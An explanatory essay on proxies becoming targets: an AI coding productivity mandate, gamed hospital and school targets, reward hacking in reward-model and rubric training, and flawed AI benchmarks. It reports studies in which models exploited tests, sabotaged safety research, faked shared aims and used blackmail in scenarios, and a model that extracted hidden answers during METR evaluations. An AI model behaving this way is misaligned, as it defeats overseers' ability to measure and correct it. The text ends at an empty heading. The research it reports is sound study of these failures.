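In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI. He measured productivity by the number of *pull requests* merged per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally inspect before merging it into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

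The company reached its target. Active developers went from an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. But output rose by only about 10 per cent around the date of the announcement. Most of the increase came after each developer started using AI tools, and it grew as they used the tools more. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, adjusting for company-wide changes each month. With this more cautious method, they estimated that AI raised output by about 50 per cent. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

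The researchers found few signs of gaming. The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which makes it unlikely that engineers were deliberately splitting their work into smaller pieces. The extra lines are weaker evidence that the work was useful, because an AI tool can write 61 lines almost as easily as 35. New features and bug fixes grew faster than pull requests overall, which suggests that engineers weren't padding the count with routine maintenance. They worked about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the increase in pull requests.

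The main cost was in code review, which the target didn't count:

| Share of pull requests with | Before the mandate | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. Most of the extra reviews were approvals without comment. Review also spreads knowledge of the code among colleagues, and a company could lose this benefit for some time before anyone noticed.

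We can't blame all of this on the target. Developers who write more code with AI will create more work for reviewers even if no one tells them to double their output. To separate the target's effect from that of the tools, we would need to compare this company with a similar one that had the same tools but no target. But the target did give managers a number that reflected the faster writing without the less thorough review.

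Nobody measured whether the company's customers got better software. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they had no data on defects, outages or how easy the code will be to maintain.

### From code to software that people use

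In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 people, matching developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with similar developers from a year earlier. They estimate that AI tools raised the number of commits, or saved changes to the code, by up to 180 per cent, the number of projects people worked on by 50 per cent, and releases of finished software by only 30 per cent. A count of coding activity can therefore rise much faster than what users get, though the study didn't look at a target.

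Part of the gap between the 180 per cent rise in commits and the 30 per cent rise in releases arises because the two figures cover different tools. In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, an MIT Sloan article about the study, Eastwood explains that the researchers didn't estimate an effect on releases for the most autonomous tools because those tools can't release software themselves. Without them, commits rose by 140 per cent, which is a fairer figure to compare with 30, though the gap is still large.

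The researchers attribute it to bottlenecks, since people still have to review, test and launch what AI writes. Suppose writing code is a third of the work in a release. If AI made writing code instant and changed nothing else, a developer could finish only 1.5 times as many releases. A manager who counted commits would see a much bigger improvement.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four marketplaces for apps and other software. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, though not much in one of the marketplaces. Total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of the four, and a larger share of new apps now fail to find even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them, but we can't tell which from the data. The data also leave out software that firms build for themselves or sell to other firms. Users don't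 seem to have lost anything, but they have gained far less than we would expect from the amount of new code.

Some employers require their staff to use AI. Shopify called effective AI use "a fundamental expectation" of all its staff, and Coinbase dismissed engineers who didn't adopt the tools, according to He and colleagues. A firm could go further and rank its staff by how much AI they use, but this would be an even weaker proxy than pull requests. At the company in the study, monthly spending on one AI coding tool rose about 20-fold between July 2025 and April 2026, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold. The heaviest users did increase their output most, so usage was somewhat informative to managers when nobody was ranked by it. But if a ranking affected people's jobs, an engineer could climb it by leaving an AI agent running overnight on a task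 that nobody needed.

### Why some gamed targets still helped

How much people cheat is a poor guide to how much harm a target does. A&E staff admitted patients just to stop the waiting-time clock, yet fewer patients died. Surgeons could improve their report cards without recording anything false, and sicker patients did worse. It seems more useful to ask how the easiest way of raising the number affects the people the target is supposed to help.

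| What counted | A tempting shortcut | Separate evidence about the goal |
|---|---|---|
| A&E stays under four hours | Admit patients to stop the clock | Fewer deaths |
| New eye appointments | Postpone follow-ups | At least 25 patients lost vision |
| Deaths after bypass surgery | Refuse the sickest patients | Worse health, especially for sicker patients |
| Exam results, Kenya | Hold extra exam practice | No gain on other exams |
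| Exam results, India | Drill pupils for the test | Gains in subjects without a bonus |
| Pass rates, Texas | Exempt weak pupils | Better or worse adult outcomes, depending on the school |
| Merged pull requests | Review code less carefully | None on customers |

In A&E, the shortcut mostly wasted money, and to meet the target staff also had to treat people sooner, which is good for patients in itself. In the eye department and the heart hospitals, the shortcut took care away from people who badly needed it. The Kenyan exam practice falls in between, since it used up teachers' time but probably did pupils little damage.

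In several of the harmful cases, staff could control the denominator of the rate they were judged on. A surgeon's death rate covers only the people she agrees to operate on, and a Texas school's pass rate covered only the pupils it didn't exempt. A&E departments had much less choice about whom they counted, although keeping patients in ambulances was an attempt to gain more. One remedy is to count everyone who needed help, as Dranove and colleagues did by including heart patients who never had surgery. This works better for judging a region than a single surgeon, who can't be responsible for people she never met.

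These few cases come from different countries and decades, so this is a pattern to look for in other targets rather than an established rule. An average can also hide who is harmed when results improve overall. The patients who survived because of the four-hour target were different people from those who went blind waiting for a follow-up, and saving many lives doesn't make up for the harm to those who lost their sight. The eye department could have protected its patients by tracking overdue follow-ups as well as new appointments.

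People found out about the lost sight only because staff had filled in clinical incident forms for all the patients, and nobody's star rating depended on those forms. A software company could keep a similar record of outages, security flaws and customer complaints, starting before it sets a target and without tying bonuses to it. Without such a record, managers at the company in He and colleagues' study can show that engineers merge twice as many changes, but they can't tell whether customers are better off.

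## Does training AI systems on a score produce the same failure?

Many modern AI systems spend part of their training raising a score. In *reinforcement learning*, a system tries something and receives a number called a reward, and training then makes whatever earned a high reward more likely. Rewards are fairly simple to assign in chess, because a program can check who won. But no program can check whether a patient has received good advice, so developers ask people which of two answers they prefer and train a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict their choices. The reward model can then score millions of answers without people reading them. Its score is a proxy for what people want, and also a target, because training selects for it.

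*Reward hacking* is getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites a system learning a boat-racing game that spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the course.

### A reward model in place of people

Measuring how far a reward model departs from people's opinions is expensive because researchers have to keep asking people. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of the AI company OpenAI replaced the people with a large reward model and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models to predict its choices. They then optimized a language model against a small reward model and used the gold model to check whether the answers were improving.

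They optimized in two ways, with reinforcement learning and with *best-of-n*. In best-of-n, the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest, much as the firm in the earlier example hired the highest scorer of 100 candidates. With both methods, the gold score tended to rise at first and then fall, while the small reward model's score kept climbing.

For best-of-n, this curve fitted the gold scores well:

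true reward = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the original model would have written. (It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.) α is how fast true reward rises at first, and β is how fast the gains shrink as d grows. If α is 1 and β is 0.1, true reward peaks at 2.5 when d is 5 and is back to zero when d is 10. At that point the model is no better than it was at the start, even though the reward model gives it a high score.

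Those values of d are only for illustration, because in best-of-n, d grows very slowly as the number of answers rises. The largest test used 60,000 answers per question, which gives a d of about 3.2, and reaching 5 would take about 200 billion. Reinforcement learning can reach much larger values of d because each step builds on the one before, and its penalty term grows with the logarithm of d instead of d itself. Gao and his co-authors chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 answers, and it still predicted the results at 60,000.

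Larger reward models did better, and so did those trained on more comparisons. A larger language model didn't exploit the reward model any more than a smaller one did, which is surprising if we expect more capable agents to be better at gaming the score. However, this result comes from only two sizes of language model.

The fall in true reward also shows that random error can't be the whole explanation. In the hiring example, where the errors followed a bell curve, stricter selection never made the result worse. Something else must have gone wrong, such as heavy-tailed errors or answers so unusual that the reward model hadn't been trained to score them.

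The gold model was only an imitation of human preferences, so the experiment couldn't detect mistakes that all such models share. The language models are also several generations old. But *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning version of the curve also fits newer methods that train a model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model.

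### Is any proxy safe to maximize?

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy *unhackable* if raising it can never lower the true reward. Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If she rewards it only for the attic, it will clean the attic alone rather than the other two rooms together, leaving her with one clean room instead of two. If she rewards it for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable. Any change that earns the robot another point gives her one more clean room from that pair and at worst leaves the kitchen dirty, so she never ends up worse off.

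That holds only if the robot cleans each room either every day or never. Suppose it can also clean a room on some days but not others. A robot that cleans only the attic earns a reward of 1 a day and is worth 1 to the owner. A robot that cleans the kitchen every day and the bedroom nine days in ten earns an average of 0.9 a day but is worth 1.9. Training on the reward would favour the robot that cleans only the attic.

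Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If a system can choose its actions with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every possible behaviour as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards scores all behaviours equally. If the system has only finitely many possible behaviours, some useful unhackable proxy always exists, but it may be hard to find.

The theorem is less worrying for developers than it sounds. A proxy counts as hackable if it ranks even one pair of behaviours the wrong way round, including behaviours that training would never come across. A robot learning to wash dishes might in principle solve climate change and get no reward for it, but developers don't need to worry about that case. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a milder test, which counts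 optimizing for a proxy as hacking only if the system ends up with less true reward than an ordinary starting policy. In the best-of-n example, going past a d of 5 loses some of the improvement, but only going past 10 would count as hacking by this definition.

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues measured how often true reward falls. They ran about 30,000 trials in small artificial worlds, such as grids of squares that an agent moves around. True reward rose and then dropped in 19.3 per cent of the trials. That figure depends on the worlds and rewards they chose, so we can't apply it to a chatbot, but it shows that the drop is common though not inevitable.

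Their explanation adds walls to the picture of two arrows that illustrated distortion in the multitask model. Every possible behaviour is a point inside a solid with flat walls, and training moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If the arrow for the true goal is less than 90 degrees from that direction, both rewards rise at first. When training reaches a wall, it turns and follows the wall, and the new direction may lead away from the true goal. More training means more of these turns, and so more chances for this to happen.

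A developer who knows the largest possible angle between the proxy and the true reward can also work out when to stop training, before any true reward within that angle could start to fall. This rule prevented a drop in every trial. But it also lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because guarding against the worst case meant stopping many runs that would have kept improving.

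If the real angle is larger than she thought, the guarantee fails. She could estimate the angle from experts' judgements, but experts can also be wrong about what they value. These results suggest that the limit on optimization that Maier and colleagues propose could work, but it would be expensive and would require some knowledge of the proxy's errors.

### Training against written rubrics

Developers now often use a *rubric*, a list of criteria for a good answer, to train models on open-ended questions. For a medical question, one criterion might be that the answer tells the patient to call an ambulance, and another that it mentions side effects. A second model, the grader, decides which criteria the answer meets, and the reward is usually a weighted sum of those decisions. A rubric is easier to inspect than a reward model because anyone can read it and see what is missing.

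A rubric can fail because the grader gives credit for something the answer didn't do, or because the rubric leaves out something important, even if the grader is right about every criterion. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained models on medical and science questions with either a weak grader or a stronger one, and had a panel of three leading AI models check the results.

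At regular intervals they looked at the criteria that the grader had just begun to credit, and counted how many of these all three panel members rejected:

| Grader during training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

The graders made ordinary mistakes. They gave full credit for half of a two-part requirement, assumed the answer had said something it only implied, or accepted anything on roughly the right topic. The mix of mistakes hardly changed during training. The models got better at earning points from errors that graders were already making, and don't seem to have invented cleverer tricks.

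The stronger grader reduced this problem but couldn't fix the rubric's flaws. AI judges preferred the trained model when they used the rubric, but preferred the model as it was before training when they compared the quality of the answers without it. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant, like those of a student who writes down everything he knows in case some of it earns a mark. The AI judges have their own biases, so it would be useful to repeat this comparison with doctors.

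*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests clinical advice against physicians' criteria that weren't used in training. After training, models covered more of the rubric, but their advice became less appropriate. One answer gave the instruction to call 911 only after 2,165 characters.

The paper attributes the loss to adding up points, which lets a model make up for missing the vital decision with advice nobody asked for. Grouping the same criteria so that a model had to meet them together recovered a third of the loss, while shortening the answers recovered almost none. The support engineer's work was similar, since no number of answered tickets could fully replace the repairs. A reward that adds up points doesn't account for this, even if every criterion is correct.

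Some remedies resemble those economists propose for people. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes removing a random selection of criteria at each training step so a model can't rely on the same easy points every time, much as Bentham wanted to keep civil-service candidates guessing. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs the rubric before training starts. Dropping criteria can't help with a flaw that no criterion covers, so developers will probably need both methods.

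A simple model in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) helps explain why training finds these flaws. It treats a grader's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. Noise tends to cancel out over thousands of answers, but bias doesn't, because a grader that favours long answers, or answers that assure the reader they're correct, rewards them every time.

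### When cheating on a task spreads

Reward hacking also happens in leading commercial models. In June 2025, METR, an organization that tests AI systems, described examples of such models exploiting the scoring software or visible test cases instead of doing the task. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) point out in *EvalSafetyGap* that these examples come from particular tasks and don't show how common the behaviour is.

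In a study that the AI company Anthropic published in November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models on programming tasks whose tests a model could pass without solving the problem. Models that learned to cheat this way also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share their developers' aims, although nobody had trained them to do so.

The researchers then changed only how they described the task. When the training instructions said that reward hacking was acceptable, models still cheated, but the cheating no longer led to wider misconduct. This method is called *inoculation prompting*. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports an early test on a small model trained only on programming answers that cheated. With two of the four instructions that encouraged cheating, the model did better after training than before it.

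Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated the Anthropic experiment with a publicly available model. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by storing the expected answers, and the instructions hinted at both tricks. They then put the model in invented workplaces where it could misbehave. In one, it could use blackmail to stop the company from installing a system to monitor it. In another, it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules, which would lead the company to expand the model's role.

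Models that had learned to cheat misbehaved more than models that had not. If the instructions had said that cheating counted as good behaviour in this case, the models that learned to cheat misbehaved only about as much as the others.

Jose and Stastny also tried to teach the same idea in advance. They trained the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, defended it in debates and approved of its own cheating. But when it learned to cheat, it misbehaved more than models that had not been trained on the documents, with misconduct scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five. Even before the model learned to cheat, the documents had made it behave somewhat worse in the monitoring scenario, but the gap remained when the researchers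 excluded that scenario.

The effect of framing isn't settled, because these results come from only a few runs of one model, and another replication in 2026 found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting. If the effect is real, the amount of cheating alone can't explain the spread of misconduct. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) suggests that a shortcut can grow into a general habit of pursuing whatever the evaluator rewards. But the models that had permission to cheat also cheated, so they should have picked up the same habit.

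It seems more likely that a model links forbidden cheating with other bad behaviour, perhaps because the two go together in the human writing it learned from. Jose and Stastny think their documents failed because they had to override this link. When they instead used documents to connect reward hacking with particular ethical views not already linked to it, models that learned to cheat took on those views.

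Similarly, people who lie in a bluffing game, where the rules allow it, don't usually become liars at home. But a clerk who falsifies records every day against the rules may start to reconsider what else he is willing to do.

### Is a trained model like a value-captured person?

Nguyen's captured people start with a rich value and end up with a thinner one. An agent in a grid world starts with roughly random behaviour, so there is nothing for the score to displace. The case of language models is less clear. The model in Jose and Stastny's experiment had already learned from a great deal of human writing, and its developers had trained it to follow instructions. It behaved worse after learning to cheat, so training displaced something. But the experiment measured behaviour, and we can't tell from that alone whether the model lost anything we should call a value.

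We also can't assume that a model trained on a reward comes to want the reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner argues that the training procedure uses reward to strengthen whatever the system was doing when the reward arrived. The system needn't have any idea of reward, let alone care about it. For example, a model rewarded when its code passes tests might learn to write good code, to please users, to make tests pass or to seek reward itself. All four could earn the same reward in training, so a high reward doesn't show which it learned.

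Maier and colleagues reach a related conclusion in a different way. They note that even a leading textbook describes reinforcement learning as producing agents whose goal is to maximize reward. In practice, they argue, training never finds the behaviour that earns the most reward, because models have limited capacity, training data are finite and the search stops early. They don't find this reassuring, because it means developers couldn't be sure what they had produced even if the reward were perfect.

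The tests for the hotel manager who chases survey scores can help here, with some changes. Taking away the reward shows little, because a finished model no longer receives any and keeps the habits it learned in training. Telling a model that the tests for its code are broken and that the user needs working code would be more informative. A model that had mistaken the tests for the goal should stop trying to pass them. One that wrote the expected answers into its code anyway might be acting out of habit or might be aiming at the tests themselves. Ignoring the code and looking for a way to change its recorded score would be better evidence that its goal was the score.

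Studying how the scorer works would be weaker evidence. An agent could do that to help it finish its task, just as a student who asks what will be in the exam may also want to learn the subject.

Asking a model what it values may not help much either. The statement by Jose and Stastny's model that reward hacking was compatible with good behaviour was a poor guide to how later training would change the model. Nguyen's academic similarly talks about truth but follows citations. The causes could be quite different, though, since the academic once cared about truth and can notice and regret that he has stopped.

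The comparison works better for the people who train the models. In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main training runs, the grader's score was highest at or very near the end, but with the weak grader, the panel's scores peaked much earlier. On HealthBench, a separate test of medical answers, the model trained with the weak grader also peaked early, at step 200, and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. A developer who watched only the training score would have kept the later, worse model, believing it was her best.

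She might care about patients the whole time, so this would be surrogation and not a change in her values. She would also have a financial incentive to make the mistake, because the strong grader costs substantially more to run. If her company then promoted people for raising the training score, she might stop looking for evidence that the score was misleading. All of this could happen whether or not the model has goals.

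Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that takes fewer resources to measure. They had the model write answers with the rubric, then calculated how likely it would have been to write the same answers without it. As the model learns to meet the rubric's criteria, the likelihoods with and without the rubric should move closer together. In every run, this measure of closeness peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's scores. Developers could use it to decide when to stop training, but it misses the same problems the rubric misses, and it would become less trustworthy if they started training models to raise it.

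### Fuller accounts of value

If the problem is that a score captures too little of what people care about, developers could try to give AI systems a fuller account. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes a version of this. It argues that an AI system can follow its operator's intentions perfectly and still do harm if the operator's goals conflict with everyone else's, so both AI systems and the institutions around them need to serve what people value. It also argues that preference rankings can't distinguish a lasting value from a passing wish, and that plain text has too little structure to do so reliably.

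The paper proposes *thick models of value*, which are structured representations of values and norms that let a system distinguish them from other wants and apply them in new situations. Suppose a woman keeps clicking on stories that make her angry. Her clicks suggest that she wants more of them. A thick model might record that she reads the news to understand her city, and treat the clicks as lapses. Her reason for reading is close to what Nguyen thinks a step counter or a ranking leaves out.

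Skalse and colleagues' theorem gives some support to such proposals. A reward for a narrow task, treated as a proxy for everything people value, will nearly always be hackable, which suggests that a safe reward would have to include those broader values. But they suspect that this may be too hard, and mention alternatives that don't try to maximize a reward, such as imitating people or choosing at random from a group of good options instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. Choosing at random gives up some quality, but it makes the system less likely to pick an option that scores well only because of an enormous error in the score.

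The rubric experiments give reason to doubt that a fuller description is enough. A rubric with many criteria describes a good medical answer in much more detail than a single preference score does, yet models still learned to satisfy the rubric while giving worse answers. To turn a thick model of value into a reward, developers have to decide how much each value counts and how to combine them, and training will then push the system to exploit errors in the resulting score. A thick model may be more useful for helping a system reason about an unfamiliar case than for scoring the system.

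Scale is also a problem, because an AI system that serves millions of people would need a standard way to record their values. If Nguyen is right, that standard would probably leave out whatever is hard to explain to strangers. The system could ask each user and adjust, which a national ranking can't do. But someone would still have to choose the questions and decide what counts as a value instead of a passing wish. The woman, for example, might disagree with the system about which of her clicks were lapses.

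Developers could keep the fuller account out of training and use it only to check finished models, as a software firm might keep its record of outages out of bonus decisions. This protection weakens each time they discard a model that fails the check and train another, because they are then also selecting models by the check.

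## Do AI benchmark scores still measure ability?

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. It can become a target without anyone intending it. Once a benchmark is well known, developers publish their scores on it when they launch a model, and customers and journalists compare them. A team choosing between two versions of its next model then has a reason to release the one that scores higher. So the score affects which models people use, even if nobody trained a model on the questions.

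A benchmark score can mislead for several reasons, and each needs a different check:

| Problem | Effect on the score | One way to check |
|---|---|---|
| The model has seen the questions or answers | Too high | Write new questions of similar difficulty |
| The developer reports only its best result | Too high | Publish every result |
| The grading is faulty | Too high or too low | Have experts inspect the grading |
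| The developer has tuned the model to please the raters | High with these raters, perhaps not with others | Use different raters, or measure results |
| The test has weak construct validity | Accurate, but about some other ability | Compare it with tests of the same ability and of different ones |

Faulty grading can cause a benchmark to understate a model's ability, as it did in a widely used coding test, though critics of AI tend to focus on errors that make scores too high.

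### A leaderboard that people vote on

On Chatbot Arena, a website that opened in 2023, visitors type a request, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that estimates each competitor's strength from who beat whom. On the usual scale, a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64 per cent of their contests, and one that leads by 10 points should win about 51 per cent.

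*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed data on about two million of these contests and found that some companies privately tested many versions of a model on the site and published only the score of the version they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it launched Llama 4. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, an AI company whose own models compete on the leaderboard, and they acknowledge this.

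A company that submits several versions of a model and keeps the best score is like the firm that hires the highest scorer of 100 candidates. In both cases, some of the winner's lead is luck. Researchers showed this by submitting the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked in between. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

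LMArena, which runs the site, disputes much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It points out that the margins of error for the two identical models overlap, so the 17-point gap is ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that picks the best of many noisy scores benefits from the noise.

The size of the benefit depends on how many votes each version gets. The experiment's margins of error were about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11. If a company tested 27 identical models with that much noise, the highest scorer would score about 22 points too high on average. A simulation by Singh and colleagues suggests larger gains, but they report them inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena objects that they chose the spread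 of scores in the simulation arbitrarily, and estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks towards zero as new votes come in.

LMArena is right that new votes will eventually remove the part of the gain that comes from luck. Any real difference between the versions will remain, and LMArena thinks it's good for companies to find their best model this way. But Simon Willison, a programmer who criticized LMArena's first response, notes that hiding the other scores also hides how good a company is at building useful models. A company whose 27 versions all do well is presumably better at it than one with one good version and 26 poor ones.

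The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues believe only some companies knew they could test many versions. LMArena says any developer may do so if the site has capacity, and that it published its testing policy in March 2024. It promised to state this rule explicitly. It also promised that if more than 10 models were in private testing at once, it would mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes arrived.

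Companies can also train models to suit the site's voters. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 per cent, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test based on Arena requests, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but its performance on other tasks improved little. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI model as the judge, so the result is weak evidence about the real leaderboard. The experiment still shows that a model can get much better at one kind of request, or at scoring well with one judge, without improving much elsewhere. Google and OpenAI have the most opportunity to train models this way, since each received about a fifth of all Arena data.

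### What does a reasoning test measure?

A test can have secret questions and perfect grading and still measure the wrong ability. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences up to 2024. Most of the papers defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but 47.8 per cent of the definitions were of contested ideas such as "harmlessness". Only 53.4 per cent of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to.

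Even fewer, 16 per cent, used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Such checks matter when scores are close. If a model gets 80 per cent on a test of 200 questions, the margin of error is about 5.5 points either way, so a rival that gets 83 per cent may not be any better.

The choice of questions can also limit what a score means. Bean and colleagues cite AIME, an American school mathematics contest that pupils sit without calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score wouldn't predict how well it handles large numbers.

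The review examined what benchmark designers wrote about their tests. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) looked at how models performed. They adapted a method that Donald Campbell, of Campbell's law, published with Donald Fiske in 1959. Under this method, two tests of the same ability should rank people in a similar order and agree more with each other than with tests of a different ability.

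Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Rankings on reasoning tests agreed with rankings on knowledge tests about as closely as with rankings on other reasoning tests. Safety benchmarks with the same label, such as bias or refusal of harmful requests, often ranked the models in quite different orders.

The study didn't adjust for general ability, so the result for reasoning and knowledge may only mean that strong models are better at nearly everything. A high score on a reasoning test would then be good evidence that a model is strong overall, but not that it is especially good at reasoning. The result for safety is harder to interpret, because "bias" may cover several unrelated problems.

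BBQ, a safety test meant to measure social bias, seems to measure reasoning more than bias. For example, a question might say that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then ask who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Models' accuracy rankings on BBQ agreed more closely with their rankings on reasoning tests than with those on other bias tests. Desai and colleagues say that companies often report BBQ accuracy as the only measure of bias in recent commercial releases, so a company could appear to have made its model fairer when it had only improved the model's reasoning.

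### Coding tests that reject working code

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. For each problem, a model gets a description of a bug and the code from before the fix. It succeeds if its new code passes hidden tests. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems from an earlier benchmark and removing the flawed ones.

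In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently. At least 59.4 per cent of them had serious flaws. In one, the hidden tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description didn't mention, so a working solution that used a different name would fail. In another, the description mentioned only one of the three faults that the original programmer had fixed together, but the tests checked all three.

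The 59.4 per cent covers only problems that OpenAI chose because a model had often failed them, so it isn't an estimate for the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16 per cent of the 500. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score about 84 per cent. The best score at the time was 80.9 per cent, so a model that was better at programming had little room to score higher.

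OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the answers. For some problems, every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description. Google's Gemini 3 Flash could do this for one problem when given only the problem's identification number, and its output included the line numbers of the change. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. On one of these, its written reasoning included details from the release notes of a later version of the software.

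OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) had introduced as a harder test built from code that models hadn't been trained on. In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew this recommendation too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review by AI agents and researchers found 200 of the 731 public tasks broken (27.4 per cent), while experienced engineers found 249 (34.1 per cent). Some tests rejected good solutions, and others could accept incomplete ones.

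The best score on these tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. The second figure is suspiciously high, because it corresponds to about 587 tasks and only 531 were sound by the first count. The best model must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks. Lax tests were the main fault in only about 30 tasks, so it passed at least two dozen that were broken in some other way, such as by requiring something the description left out. The model may have worked out what the tests required from the surrounding code, or it may have had access to the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the test after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' saved histories.

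But broken tasks can't explain the whole improvement. Even if the earlier model passed none of the 200 broken tasks and the later one passed all of them, the pass rate on the sound tasks would still have risen from 32 to 73 per cent. With the engineers' higher count of broken tasks, it would have risen from 35 to 70 per cent. Leaked answers to sound tasks could account for some of this rise, but nobody has shown that they account for most of it.

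A pass rate on either benchmark depends on a hidden judgement about what counts as solving a problem. The original programmers wrote their tests to check one particular fix, and they could discuss unclear requirements with colleagues. The benchmarks' designers then used the same tests to decide whether any other fix was acceptable.

### Three answers for a model that cheated

METR (2026) had a different problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. In one task, the model extracted hidden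 source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it submitted code designed to reveal what the hidden tests contained.

The estimate depends on how METR counts these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

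METR normally counts cheating as failure, which makes sense if we want to know whether the model will do the work we ask for. On that basis, Transformer puts GPT-5.6 Sol about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below its Claude Mythos. But a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so the 11.3-hour estimate could understate what GPT-5.6 Sol can do.

Counting cheating as success overstates ability, because finding an answer in a hidden file doesn't show that the model could have written the program. Leaving those attempts out removes all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, so it isn't a neutral compromise. The remaining data leave the estimate so uncertain that its upper limit is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

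METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded that the model's abilities weren't far beyond those of other leading models, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other test results that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI also had the right to approve the post before publication. METR says this review didn't change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

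METR thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a clearer ban on looking for hidden files might have given the same model a different time horizon.

### One model, two scores

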